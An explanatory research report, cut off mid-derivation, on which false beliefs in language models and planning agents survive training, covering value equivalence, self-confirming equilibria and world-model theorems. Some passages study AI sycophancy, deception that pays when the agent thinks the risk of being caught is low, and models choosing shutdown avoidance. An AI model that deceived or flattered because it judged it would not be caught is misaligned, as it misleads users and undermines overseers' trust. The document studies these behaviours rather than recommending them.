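# Which beliefs does training correct? Accuracy and error beyond the reach of task reward in AI systems

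## The argument and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters, until its output scores well. During training the model acquires beliefs about chemistry and programming libraries, and also about itself and the people who use it. Some of these beliefs are false. Developers rely mostly on the score to remove the false ones, and this works for a wide range of beliefs, since a model with wrong beliefs about arithmetic scores worse on arithmetic. This report is about which false beliefs training corrects, which it leaves alone and which it makes worse.

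### How developers train a language model

Training has two main stages. In a typical description, Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, its September 2026 model, on large and diverse datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

In pretraining the model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The procedure compares this with the token that did come next and shifts the parameters so as to make that token more probable. The quantity that it drives down is the prediction loss, which *PretrainRL* (2026) gives in a form equivalent to this:

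loss = − average over the training text of Σ log P(token *i* | all tokens before *i*)

A confident wrong guess adds a great deal to the loss, more than a hedged guess does. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the amount of training text at more than 10 trillion tokens.

Predicting text well requires knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and continues with a worked solution, which a model can predict only if it can multiply. But the model is trained to predict the text whether or not it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference between prediction and accuracy with a degenerate model that answers "I don't know" to everything. This model makes no errors, but it fails at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution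 of the training text.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that when training text contradicts itself, prediction filters out scattered mistakes weakly and shared mistakes hardly at all. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% there, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size in the main series put between 43.5% and 48.8% on the correct solution. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models did favour the correct solutions over one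 false rule that was constructed differently, so consistency may not fully explain the results, and these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

Most of the text also predates the model that learns from it, so it can contain little about how that particular model will run, who will use it or what will happen to its logs. The model tends to draw on human self-descriptions instead. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". They also cite a finding that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

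Post-training works on the model's own answers. The part most relevant here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another model or a person. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn in this way to produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score minus the group's average sets the direction and strength of the update. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

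"Task reward" is the score that a system's outputs or actions receive in training. Training adjusts the system to raise this score. "Capability pressure" is the combined push of prediction loss and task reward toward better performance.

Task reward reinforces whatever raises the score, which can differ from accuracy even on a question the task is about. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues set small models a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The correct probability of a changed lock is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. The hammer is the better choice once that probability passes about 44%. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the correct probabilities. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the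 time. Their decisions improved, but the rates at which they chose the hammer moved further from the correct probabilities because, as the paper puts it, "the reward does not pay for calibrated beliefs". These rates measure actions, so the model could still hold a correct estimate internally. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports a related gap in tasks where a model must gather information before it answers. Reward rose during training, while a measure of how well the model updated its beliefs improved little.

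### The argument in premises

A belief here is a state of the system that represents something as true and can guide its answers and actions. Philosophers dispute whether language models have such states. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world but points out that not every representation is a belief; a person can picture snow in the street without thinking it is there. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The argument below relies most on use. Every method of measuring a model's beliefs is open to dispute.

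1. Training updates a system only in response to its score.
2. The score depends only on behaviour, that is, on what the system writes and does.
3. A belief affects the score only through behaviour that would have been different without it.

Training therefore corrects a false belief only if the error changes the system's behaviour during training and that change lowers its score. A disciplined belief is one that training would move toward the truth if it were false.

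Developers can avoid the premise about behaviour by scoring the belief itself. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a reward computed from the exact probability that the evidence supports, which penalises a guess even when it happens to be right. The method requires a task in which someone can calculate that probability, and nobody can calculate it for most of what a model believes.

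Another doubt is that beliefs may not be fully separate, since an update aimed at one belief moves parameters that serve many others. In one run of the key-and-hammer puzzle, reinforcement learning never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules tested, but the model's probability of switching for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because the model had learned to switch after failures in general. The premises allow for this, since the update still came from scored behaviour. But a belief may then become more accurate through tests that didn't involve it, and on one view shared reasoning spreads accuracy everywhere.

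### What an error costs

The cost of a false belief is the difference that it makes to the score during training:

cost = expected training score with the true belief − expected training score with the false belief

The expectation runs over the tasks that training actually uses, and everything else about the system stays the same.

In an invented example, a coding agent scores 1 when its program passes the tests and 0 when it fails. The agent believes that a library function sorts in ascending order by default, but the default is descending. The default matters in 1 task in 20, and in half of those the mistake turns a pass into a failure. The false belief therefore lowers the agent's average score by 1/20 × 1/2 = 0.025.

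The same agent believes that only an automatic filter reads its logs, when an engineer reads them every morning. No test depends on who reads the logs, and the agent writes the same code either way, so the false belief does not lower its reward.

Suppose finally that the agent has a wrong belief about how the library handles one obscure calendar date, and that this matters once in a million tasks. Even if it fails every such task, its success rate falls by only 0.000001. A standard run in the puzzle experiments had 102,400 attempts, so a run of that size would meet such a task about 0.1 times on average. Meeting it once would hardly be enough. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had even odds of learning a rare action when they expected about 35 groups of attempts to contain a success with it. They tie that number to their own puzzle and training recipe. If it applied here, the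 agent would need about 35 million problems to have even odds of correcting the belief.

Researchers have measured roughly this kind of harm to performance in real agents. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents wrote notes to themselves in memory files, and one had recorded that blocks do not stack reliably when placed and that it should throw them instead. Deleting the false note raised the height of its tallest tower. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), adding a description of the actual state of the surroundings to an agent's history raised success rates. The experiment tested cases in which the agent had overlooked something it had observed, so the gain is weak evidence of the average harm across all tasks.

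Training does not always correct a false belief that greatly lowers reward, because it can only reinforce better behaviour that the system sometimes happens to produce. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted in a model of 4 billion parameters the false belief that "the *k*-th smallest" counts from zero. They then trained the model on its own successful solutions, keeping only tasks that it solved in one to seven of eight attempts. At the start of one run, the answer key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the model held the belief on practically every attempt and so almost never produced the right answer. Six rounds of training reduced the belief from 100% of samples to 96%. In another run it fell suddenly to 61%, and Chauhan and colleagues do not know why. The coding agent's belief about sorting could survive in the same way, despite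 lowering reward by 0.025, if the agent never tried the other default.

### Four ways for a false belief to survive

The false belief about who reads the logs is a **score-neutral error**, meaning a false belief that leaves the training score unchanged. There is no direct reason to expect more training on the same tasks to make the belief more accurate, however capable the agent becomes at them.

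The belief about the calendar date is an **untested error**, one that would lower the score in situations that training never or almost never produces. What counts as "almost never" depends on the amount of training. When the hammer was the better choice but appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the models' original training data, none of 90 runs learned to use it. Reinforcement learning reduced the models' small initial probability of using it by between a quarter and a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to use it. A system's own choices can also prevent the test. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives a formal model of an agent who always takes the action that looks best given her beliefs. If the results of that action fit her beliefs, she has no reason to revise them and can stay deluded forever.

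A **rewarded error** raises the training score because the grader makes the same mistake as the system. Chauhan and colleagues also planted a misreading of "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*", and in some runs they took the answer key from programs the model had written. The key contained the misreading on every task they audited, and after three rounds the model gave the correct reading in at most 3% of samples. With a key from a copy of the model without the misreading, it did so in 23% to 58%. Under the faulty key, a lightly planted misreading rose from 75% of samples to 83% in one run and 88% in another, but a heavily planted one fell from about 92% to 81% as other wrong answers replaced it.

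The remaining kind is the **self-fulfilling belief**, a belief about oneself that becomes true because one holds it. A coding agent that expects to fail at long tasks may give up on them early, and its record will then confirm the belief. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in models of 6.9 billion parameters by varying what the pretraining text said about AI systems. They asked the models to choose between an action in line with human intentions and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs, about 1% of the text, raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. On questions the added documents didn't cover, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still greatly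 reduced misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues conclude that models learn expectations about AI behaviour and then fulfil them. The experiment measured choices, so plain imitation of the documents could explain part of the result. If they are right, selecting for accuracy cannot favour good behaviour over bad, since a model that expects to behave well and one that expects to behave badly may both turn out to be correct.

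### Drift and distortion

A belief that doesn't affect reward can **drift**. It may stay where pretraining left it, or updates made for other reasons may move it toward or away from the truth. **Distortion** occurs when something, such as a faulty answer key, pushes a belief toward error. More of the same training should deepen a distortion, whereas the results of drift should differ when developers repeat the run.

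Chauhan and colleagues recorded what looks like drift in a control condition that left out every task on which the beliefs in question would have mattered. The model started with a false belief about how the programming language Python rounds numbers ending in .5, and gave the answer that follows from it in about 61% of samples. After three rounds, the figure was 37% in one run and 56% in the other. A second false belief, that Python will convert the text "3.0" directly into a whole number, was not a target of the experiment, but it became more common in every condition of that part of the study, rising from 14% of samples to between 19% and 38%. Such a consistent rise is odd for pure drift, and it may be a distortion whose source nobody has found.

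## Planning agents that act well on a wrong model

Researchers can only measure a language model's beliefs indirectly, so they struggle to prove that a particular false belief will survive training. This is easier to prove for an agent that plans with an explicit world model, a representation of how its environment works and what follows from each action, because theorists can compare each number in the model with its true value in the environment. They have found two kinds of error that can persist however long training lasts. Some errors don't affect the agent's reward. Others reduce it at every step, but the agent's own choices keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct them.

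### World models that give the right values

Reinforcement learning theory describes an environment as a set of states. Each action in each state has an expected reward and a probability of leading to each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, with rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step into the future.

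Planners often calculate values with the Bellman update. It takes any guess *v* about what each state is worth and replaces it with a better one:

new value of *s* = E[ r(*s*, *a*) + γ · v(*s*′) ]

Here *a* is the action the policy picks in state *s*, r is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Repeating the update makes any initial guess converge to the policy's true values.

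The update uses the transition probabilities only to average *v* over the next states, so two models with different probabilities can give the same result. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a definition. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set V of functions from states to numbers if they give the same Bellman update for every policy in Π and every function in V. An agent that performs only those updates will get the same results with either model, even if one of them is false.

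A small environment in the paper's appendix illustrates this. It has three states, which we can call home, east and west. Every step that ends at home earns 1 point, and every action in east or west leads home. At home the agent has two actions. Action A keeps it at home 60% of the time and takes it east 40% of the time. Action B keeps it at home 40% of the time, takes it east 20% and takes it west 40%. An agent that always chooses A needs 1.4 steps on average to get back home, so it earns 1/1.4 = 0.714 points per step. An agent that always chooses B needs 1.6 steps on average, so it earns 1/1.6 = 0.625.

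Suppose the agent's model swaps east and west for action A, so that A appears to lead west 40% of the time and never east. East and west are equally good because both lead straight home, so the false model also predicts 0.714 points for A. The agent chooses A and loses nothing.

Whether the error shows up under this definition depends on the choice of *v*. Let γ be 0.9 and let *v* be 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. For action A at home, both models give 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. If *v* is instead 1 in the east and 0 elsewhere, the correct model gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the false one gives 0.6. So the models are equivalent with respect to the first function but not the second.

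Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. In this example, the first function fixes the probability of staying home and the second fixes the probability of going east, so the probability of going west is fixed too. Larger environments need many more functions to determine the model. One of the paper's test environments has 68 states and 4 actions, so a model of its transitions has 67 × 68 × 4 = 18,224 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove an upper bound on how many of these stay free when the model's updates are correct for every policy on a given set of functions. With ten independent functions, the bound is 15,776. It reaches zero only with 68 independent functions, when only the exact model is acceptable.

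### When the reward changes

Suppose the agent now loses 3 points for every step that ends in the west. Action A never leads there, so it still earns 0.714 points per step, while B falls to −0.125. But the agent with the swapped model expects −0.143 from A, so it chooses B and earns 0.839 points per step less than it would with A. Its belief about where A leads is the same as before, and it lowers the agent's earnings only because the reward changed.

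Grimm and colleagues use the same environment, without the penalty, to argue that an agent with limited capacity may be better off with the less accurate model. They consider models that must give home and west the same probability after each action taken at home, so none can describe A correctly. The conventional fitting method, maximum likelihood, makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, much as pretraining does with tokens. The alternative is to match the Bellman updates, here for the function that is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. The table shows what an agent would predict and choose with each model. Every model describes B correctly, so each predicts 0.625 for B without the penalty and −0.125 with it.

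| World model | Where A leads (home / east / west) | A without penalty | Choice | A with penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% / 40% / 0% | 0.714 | A | 0.714 | A |
| East and west swapped | 60% / 0% / 40% | 0.714 | A | −0.143 | B |
| Limited, maximum likelihood | 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.588 | B | 0.059 | A |
| Limited, value equivalence | 50% / 0% / 50% | 0.667 | A | −0.333 | B |

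Without the penalty, the likelihood model leads to the wrong action because its limited capacity goes to estimating the chance of going east accurately, and that chance doesn't matter here. With the penalty, the likelihood model leads to the right action and the value-equivalent model to the wrong one, so the advantage of fitting a model to its use depends on that use staying the same.

The paper's larger experiments test the advantage but not this weakness, because none of them changed the reward after training. Agents first collected a million transitions by acting at random. Grimm and colleagues then fitted models by both methods, derived a policy from each model and ran it in the real environment. They used a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling ball, and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. To limit the models' capacity in the first two, they forced all transitions through a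 small number of intermediate categories. When they used the value functions of random policies, the value-equivalent models did better at every capacity in the maze and the ball game, especially at low capacity. With other functions, the value-equivalent models did better in most comparisons.

### Errors that remain under every policy

A planner needs only a model that gives the right values for its policies. This is a weaker requirement than correct updates for arbitrary functions, which the result about shrinking sets requires, so even an agent with varied experience may not end up with the exact model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studied the weaker requirement. A model meets it if every policy in Π has the same value in the model as in the environment. Even when Π contains every possible policy, many false models usually qualify, and any policy that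 is optimal in one of them is also optimal in the real environment.

In the simplest case, a feature of the environment, such as the background of an image, never affects reward, so a model can represent it as behaving in any way. Errors can also cancel out. In the maze of four rooms, a qualifying model included many diagonal moves that the real maze forbids, yet it gave every policy the correct value.

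Grimm and colleagues also trained randomly initialised models on six criteria, ranging from the strictest, which admits only the exact model, to the loosest, proper value equivalence. Under looser criteria, the trained models differed more from one another, and a wider range of models still planned optimally. This is what we would expect from drift, where training fixes the values but the starting point can influence which false model an agent ends up with.

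MuZero, a system from Google DeepMind that plays chess, Go and Atari video games, learns its world model in roughly this way. It turns what it observes into an internal state, a list of numbers. Its model then takes a sequence of actions and predicts the internal state after each one. From every predicted state, MuZero estimates the reward and the value, and it uses these estimates to search for good moves. In a simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse, the training loss for a sequence of K steps is:

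loss = Σ (value target − predicted value)² + Σ (actual reward − predicted reward)²

MuZero's value target combines the rewards it later received with an estimate from its own search. No term in the training loss compares a predicted internal state with the real board or screen, so the internal state can leave out anything irrelevant to reward or value.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues prove that reducing this loss also reduces an upper limit on the model's error about values. But the proof covers only the policy that MuZero currently follows, while their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. They therefore added a loss for the values of past policies, which gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games. This result fits the theory,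 although more varied training targets might also help for other reasons.

### Options that an agent never tries

Once the penalty applies, the agent with the swapped model always chooses B, so it never discovers that A doesn't lead west. Its predictions about B are correct, so nothing it observes contradicts its model.

A simpler example is a choice between two options. The first always gives 0.5 points, as the agent knows. The second gives 1 point with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.6, but the agent believes the average is 0.4. The agent therefore takes the first option every time and gets exactly what it expected. Because of its false belief, it gets an average of 0.1 fewer points per choice than it could, or 100 fewer over a thousand choices.

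If the agent instead overestimated the second option, believing it was worth 0.7 when it was really worth 0.4, it would try the option and correct the mistake. An agent that always takes the option that looks best therefore tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates.

The agent with two options is in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium with its environment, a concept from Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1993). In a Nash equilibrium, all players act optimally and have correct beliefs about how the others will act. In a self-confirming equilibrium, they still act optimally given their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to agree with what the players observe, so they can be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes.

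Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium (2016) also covers agents that cannot represent the truth at all. The agent has a limited set of hypotheses, each labelled by a parameter θ. It believes the hypotheses that best fit the data its own actions produce, and its actions are optimal given that belief. The theory measures how badly a hypothesis fits the results of an action *a* by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

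D(*a*, θ) = Σ Q(*y* | *a*) · ln [ Q(*y* | *a*) / Qθ(*y* | *a*) ]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*. Q is an outcome's true probability and Qθ is its probability according to the hypothesis. The divergence is zero for a perfect fit and positive otherwise. Each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it.

An agent that never takes the second option has no data about it, so every belief about its value fits equally well, including the false value of 0.4. Now suppose the agent can only represent values from 0.2 to 0.45 for that option. Even if it tries the option a million times and averages 0.6, its best-fitting hypothesis is 0.45, so it will go back to the option that yields 0.5.

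### Traps for language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. One of its cases is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree or give an honest correction, and a rater then approves or disapproves. The agent assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a rater who usually approves of both.

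Suppose the rater approves 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of honest ones. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6 and concludes that the rater would approve only 40% of honest answers, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. Both behaviours are Berk-Nash equilibria, although the honest agent gets more approval.

If the sycophantic agent gives honest answers a tenth of the time, the best-fitting θ is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which still favours agreement. By the paper's formula, the agent would have to answer honestly more than a quarter of the time before the evidence favoured honesty. If the rater approves of each kind of answer less than half the time, each does worse than the agent expects, and it switches back and forth between them. Xu and colleagues prove that this agent is certain to end up honest only if the rater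 approves of honest answers more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent with an accurate model would only need the rater to approve of honest answers more often than agreement.

The paper's other main case is deception. An honest action earns 10, a successful deception earns 100, and a deception that is caught earns −100, so deception has the higher expected reward only if the probability of getting caught is below (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45. Suppose the true probability is higher. An agent that can only believe in risks below 0.45 will deceive forever, whatever happens to it, while one that can only believe in risks above 0.45 will always be honest. If the agent can believe in risks on either side, honesty is an equilibrium but deception is not, because deceiving would reveal the real risk. However, an agent that has stayed honest has no evidence against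 a low estimate of the risk, so it may return to deception.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without training them. Each model made 50 choices in a row and could see its ten most recent choices and their results. In the sycophancy task, the models were reliably honest where the theory guaranteed honesty. Outcomes varied widely between runs when both answers usually won approval, and the models switched answers most often when neither did. In the deception task, prompts gave the models different beliefs about the risk. Models given an overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even when failure was nearly certain, while those given a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when the risk was zero.

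These results are weak evidence that language models have such limited beliefs of their own. A model might keep deceiving because the prompt told it to play an overconfident agent, even if it can represent the true risk. A simpler rule, repeating whatever just won approval and switching after disapproval, would produce much the same sycophancy results without any belief about the rater. The record also holds only the last ten choices, so ten honest answers in a row erase all evidence about deception, and the experiments cannot show what an agent with a full memory would learn.

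The assumptions also fit ordinary reinforcement learning poorly. A model with billions of parameters can presumably represent approval of honesty and approval of agreement separately, and the group method described earlier doesn't require the model to estimate either one. If honest answers are approved 80% of the time and agreeing ones 60%, training will on average make honest answers more likely, provided that the groups contain both. The theory fits better where an agent learns during use from its own history, or where it never produces one of the answers. Xu and colleagues present sycophancy and deception as necessary results of a wrong model, but their theorems prove this only for the restricted agents they define.

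### What exploration repairs

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. In the example with two options, an agent that tries the second option in 5% of its choices will have about 50 results from it after a thousand choices. The average of those results will be above 0.5 about nine times in ten. When it is, the agent will switch and earn the extra 0.1 per choice, provided it can represent the true value and gives these results enough weight. Language models also explore during reinforcement learning, because their attempts at a problem vary at random. But training can make a rare action even rarer before it has had a chance to succeed, as in the experiments with the key and the hammer.

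More accurate beliefs can also lead to worse behaviour. Suppose an agent avoids deception only because it overestimates the risk of getting caught, a belief it has never tested. Xu and colleagues show that if the true risk is low and the agent can represent it, the agent will learn by trying deception that it increases reward. The same applies to sycophancy. If raters prefer agreement to honesty, exploration will only make the agent more certain that they do.

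Exploration also cannot correct a belief when the agent cannot represent the truth, as with the agent whose hypotheses included no value above 0.45. More trials only make the agent more confident in the best hypothesis it has. To correct the belief, a developer would have to give the agent a wider range of hypotheses.

Exploration also doesn't fix the confusion of east and west under the original reward. An agent could visit both places a million times, but if its training only requires correct values, the transitions it observes will not correct its model. The developer could train the model directly to predict the next state, which would penalize the error even though it doesn't reduce the reward. The developer could also train the agent on many different rewards, some of which depend on the difference between east and west. Some theorems state that an agent must have an accurate world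 model if it can achieve enough different goals.

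## How varied goals force an agent to be accurate

Confusing east and west didn't reduce the agent's reward, because the reward never depended on the difference. A general agent has to pursue many goals, and with enough of them, almost any mistake about the environment will make it fail at something. It may also use the same reasoning on every subject, so that training on some questions makes its answers to others more accurate. If either effect is strong, a very capable system will have few false beliefs, even about things its developers never score.

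### The claim that reality "bites back"

The idea of shared reasoning comes from an argument about why AI systems might become capable and still have the wrong goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), wrote that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, because the system's predictions fail and training adjusts the belief. A faulty way of forming beliefs also produces bad predictions, so training repairs that too. He saw no such correction for goals, since a system can behave well in every case that training covers and still have goals its developers would reject. Yudkowsky concluded that once systems become general, their capabilities will extend further into new situations than their good behaviour will. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), made much the same prediction.

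The phrase "bites back" appears in the discussion under Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He took this as evidence that human values are easier to specify than Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had claimed. One reader then asked why it would be hard to give a model the right preferences if it learns so easily what they are.

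A defender of the institute's view answered that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong preferences. To understand psychology, astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, a system has to reason well, and a defect that keeps it from learning one of these subjects will probably cause large errors in the others. Developers can therefore give a system good habits of inference and some basic knowledge, and it will work out the rest without being taught every fact about the economy. But learning these subjects doesn't correct its preferences in the same way, since a system that cares less about human welfare may predict the motion of the planets just as well.

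If the step about defects is right, training can make a belief accurate even if no error in that belief ever lowered a score, by correcting the reasoning behind it on other questions. A coding agent that learns to find the cause of a bug from scattered traces could use the same skill to work out who reads its logs.

A critic replied that what gets corrected depends on the loss function, which the developers choose. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training will correct bad conduct as firmly as it corrects factual errors. The defender answered that a system might want to calculate digits of pi but believe that making diamonds, as its developers wish, will help it do so. It would behave like a system that wants diamonds for their own sake, so training would not favour either. The defender added that learning half of human values puts a system under no pressure to learn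 the other half. The critic disagreed, arguing that a system that has learned never to lie, but not the exceptions, will score badly wherever an exception applies, and that the feedback becomes more detailed as its mistakes become smaller.

The critic was writing about preferences, but the reply applies equally to beliefs. Another participant mentioned a person who cannot feel pain and so gets a much worse burn from a hot stove. Reality harms this person, but no signal makes them pull their hand away. Similarly, no signal corrects a false belief whose consequences never affect the score, so the general claim that reality corrects beliefs is too strong. Theorists have proved versions of a narrower claim, that good performance on enough tasks requires accuracy.

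### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt gave a modern version for an agent that must keep doing well when someone changes how part of its environment works, and that knows which change has occurred.

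A dispatcher who sends a fire engine whenever an alarm rings does well as long as only fires set off alarms. If an engineer triggers the alarm by hand to test it, a dispatcher who only knows that alarms and fires go together will send the engine for nothing, while one who knows that fires cause alarms will not. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that does well under a rich enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that influence its payoff. The theorem does not require accuracy about anything else.

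Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules never change. The agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either at the next step or at some later time. Simple goals can be combined into sequences or alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

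The agent has to satisfy one condition for every goal up to depth *n*:

agent's probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success

The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The condition concerns only the agent's performance, not how developers built or trained it.

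Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities by having the agent choose between two mutually exclusive sub-goals. Because the agent must do nearly as well as possible, its choice is evidence of which sub-goal is more likely to succeed.

A simplified case uses action A from the last section, which takes the agent from home to the east 40% of the time. Suppose the agent must try A ten times from home, and must first commit to arriving in the east either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. When *k* is 3, the better choice is "more than 3", which succeeds 62% of the time. When *k* is 4, it is "at most 4", which succeeds 63% of the time. An ideal agent therefore switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* goes from 3 to 4. It would make the same switch for any probability between about 36% and 45%, and a hundred tries would narrow that range to about one percentage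 point. An agent with the swapped model predicts that A never leads east. When *k* is 0, it would choose "at most 0", which succeeds 0.6% of the time, while "more than 0" succeeds 99.4% of the time.

The general theorem limits how far the recovered probability can be from the true probability P:

error ≤ √[ 2 · P · (1 − P) / ((*n* − 1) · (1 − δ)) ]

The table gives this limit, in percentage points, for a short and a long goal.

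| True probability | Failure rate δ | Limit at depth 10 | Limit at depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 | 24 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 73 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 15 | 1.4 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could put the chance of going east anywhere between 16% and 64% at depth 10, but only between about 38% and 42% at depth 1,000. The limit of 73 points excludes nothing, since no estimate can be that far from 40%. But even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. When the failure rate is close to zero and the goals are long, the error shrinks faster than in the table, with one part proportional to δ/√*n* and another to 1/*n*. In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as agents learned to achieve deeper goals, and they recovered accurate models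 even from agents that badly violated the condition.

The swapped model is wrong by 40 points about the chance that A leads east. With a failure rate of 0.1, the limit at depth 5 is already 37 points, so an agent that met the condition for goals of that depth could not have this model. The theorem resolves part of the worry about planning agents, because an error that does not lower an agent's return under one reward becomes impossible if the agent can pursue a modest range of goals in the same environment.

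### What the theorem leaves free

The limit on an agent's error still allows estimates of rare events to be far off in relative terms. For a transition with a probability of one in a million, the limit at depth 1,000 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 47 in a million. The agent could treat the event as impossible or as almost fifty times as likely as it is. The limit rules out an estimate of zero only when the goals are more than about 2.2 million steps deep. Richens and colleagues accept this consequence and expect agents with imperfect performance or limited horizons to learn only the more common transitions. The coding agent's mistake about an obscure calendar date could therefore survive in a very capable system.

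Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need to learn any of the transition probabilities. If an agent at home is told to be in the east after one step, it should choose action A, which leads there 40% of the time, over B, which does so 20% of the time. It would make the same choice if it believed the figures were 99% and 1%, because it only has to rank the actions. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all such goals gives no useful bound on any transition probability. This result doesn't apply to pretraining, which also looks only one token ahead, because the prediction loss scores the probabilities themselves.

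The proof needs only *n* goals, a tiny part of the whole family, but success at each must depend on the transition in question. With a thousand goals that treat east and west alike, the swapped model would be as harmless as it was under a single reward. This is value equivalence again, with a larger set of tasks. To apply the theorem to the belief about who reads the logs, we would need an agent that sees who reads them and succeeds at goals such as getting an engineer to read at least four of the next ten. Coding tasks contain no such goals. An agent may be general across everything its developers thought to test and still have no goal that depends on its own circumstances.

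The theorem also assumes that an agent performs well, and concludes that its model is accurate. It doesn't prove that training will make the agent perform well. The agent that always avoids the better of two options doesn't meet this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Finally, the recovered model is implicit in the agent's choices. A language model might act on one probability and state another when asked, and the theorem would constrain only the probability that guides its actions.

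### An agent that has to work out where it is

In both of these theorems, the agent receives a description of its task or of the change in its environment. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that gets no description of its environment and sees only its own history. It may be in any of several environments, which they call domains, and has to infer which one from that history. It remembers a summary of its history and chooses actions based on that summary and its goal.

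Their first theorem concerns two domains that call for different actions in the same state. Suppose a delivery robot works in one of two buildings that look the same. At a certain junction it should turn left in one and right in the other, and the correct turn is worth 1 point more than the wrong one. The robot always reaches the junction after five steps, and each step discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9. If the robot's expected score is within 0.1 of the best possible in both buildings, the theorem gives:

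difference between memories ≥ 1 − 2 × 0.1 / (0.9⁵ × 1) ≈ 0.66

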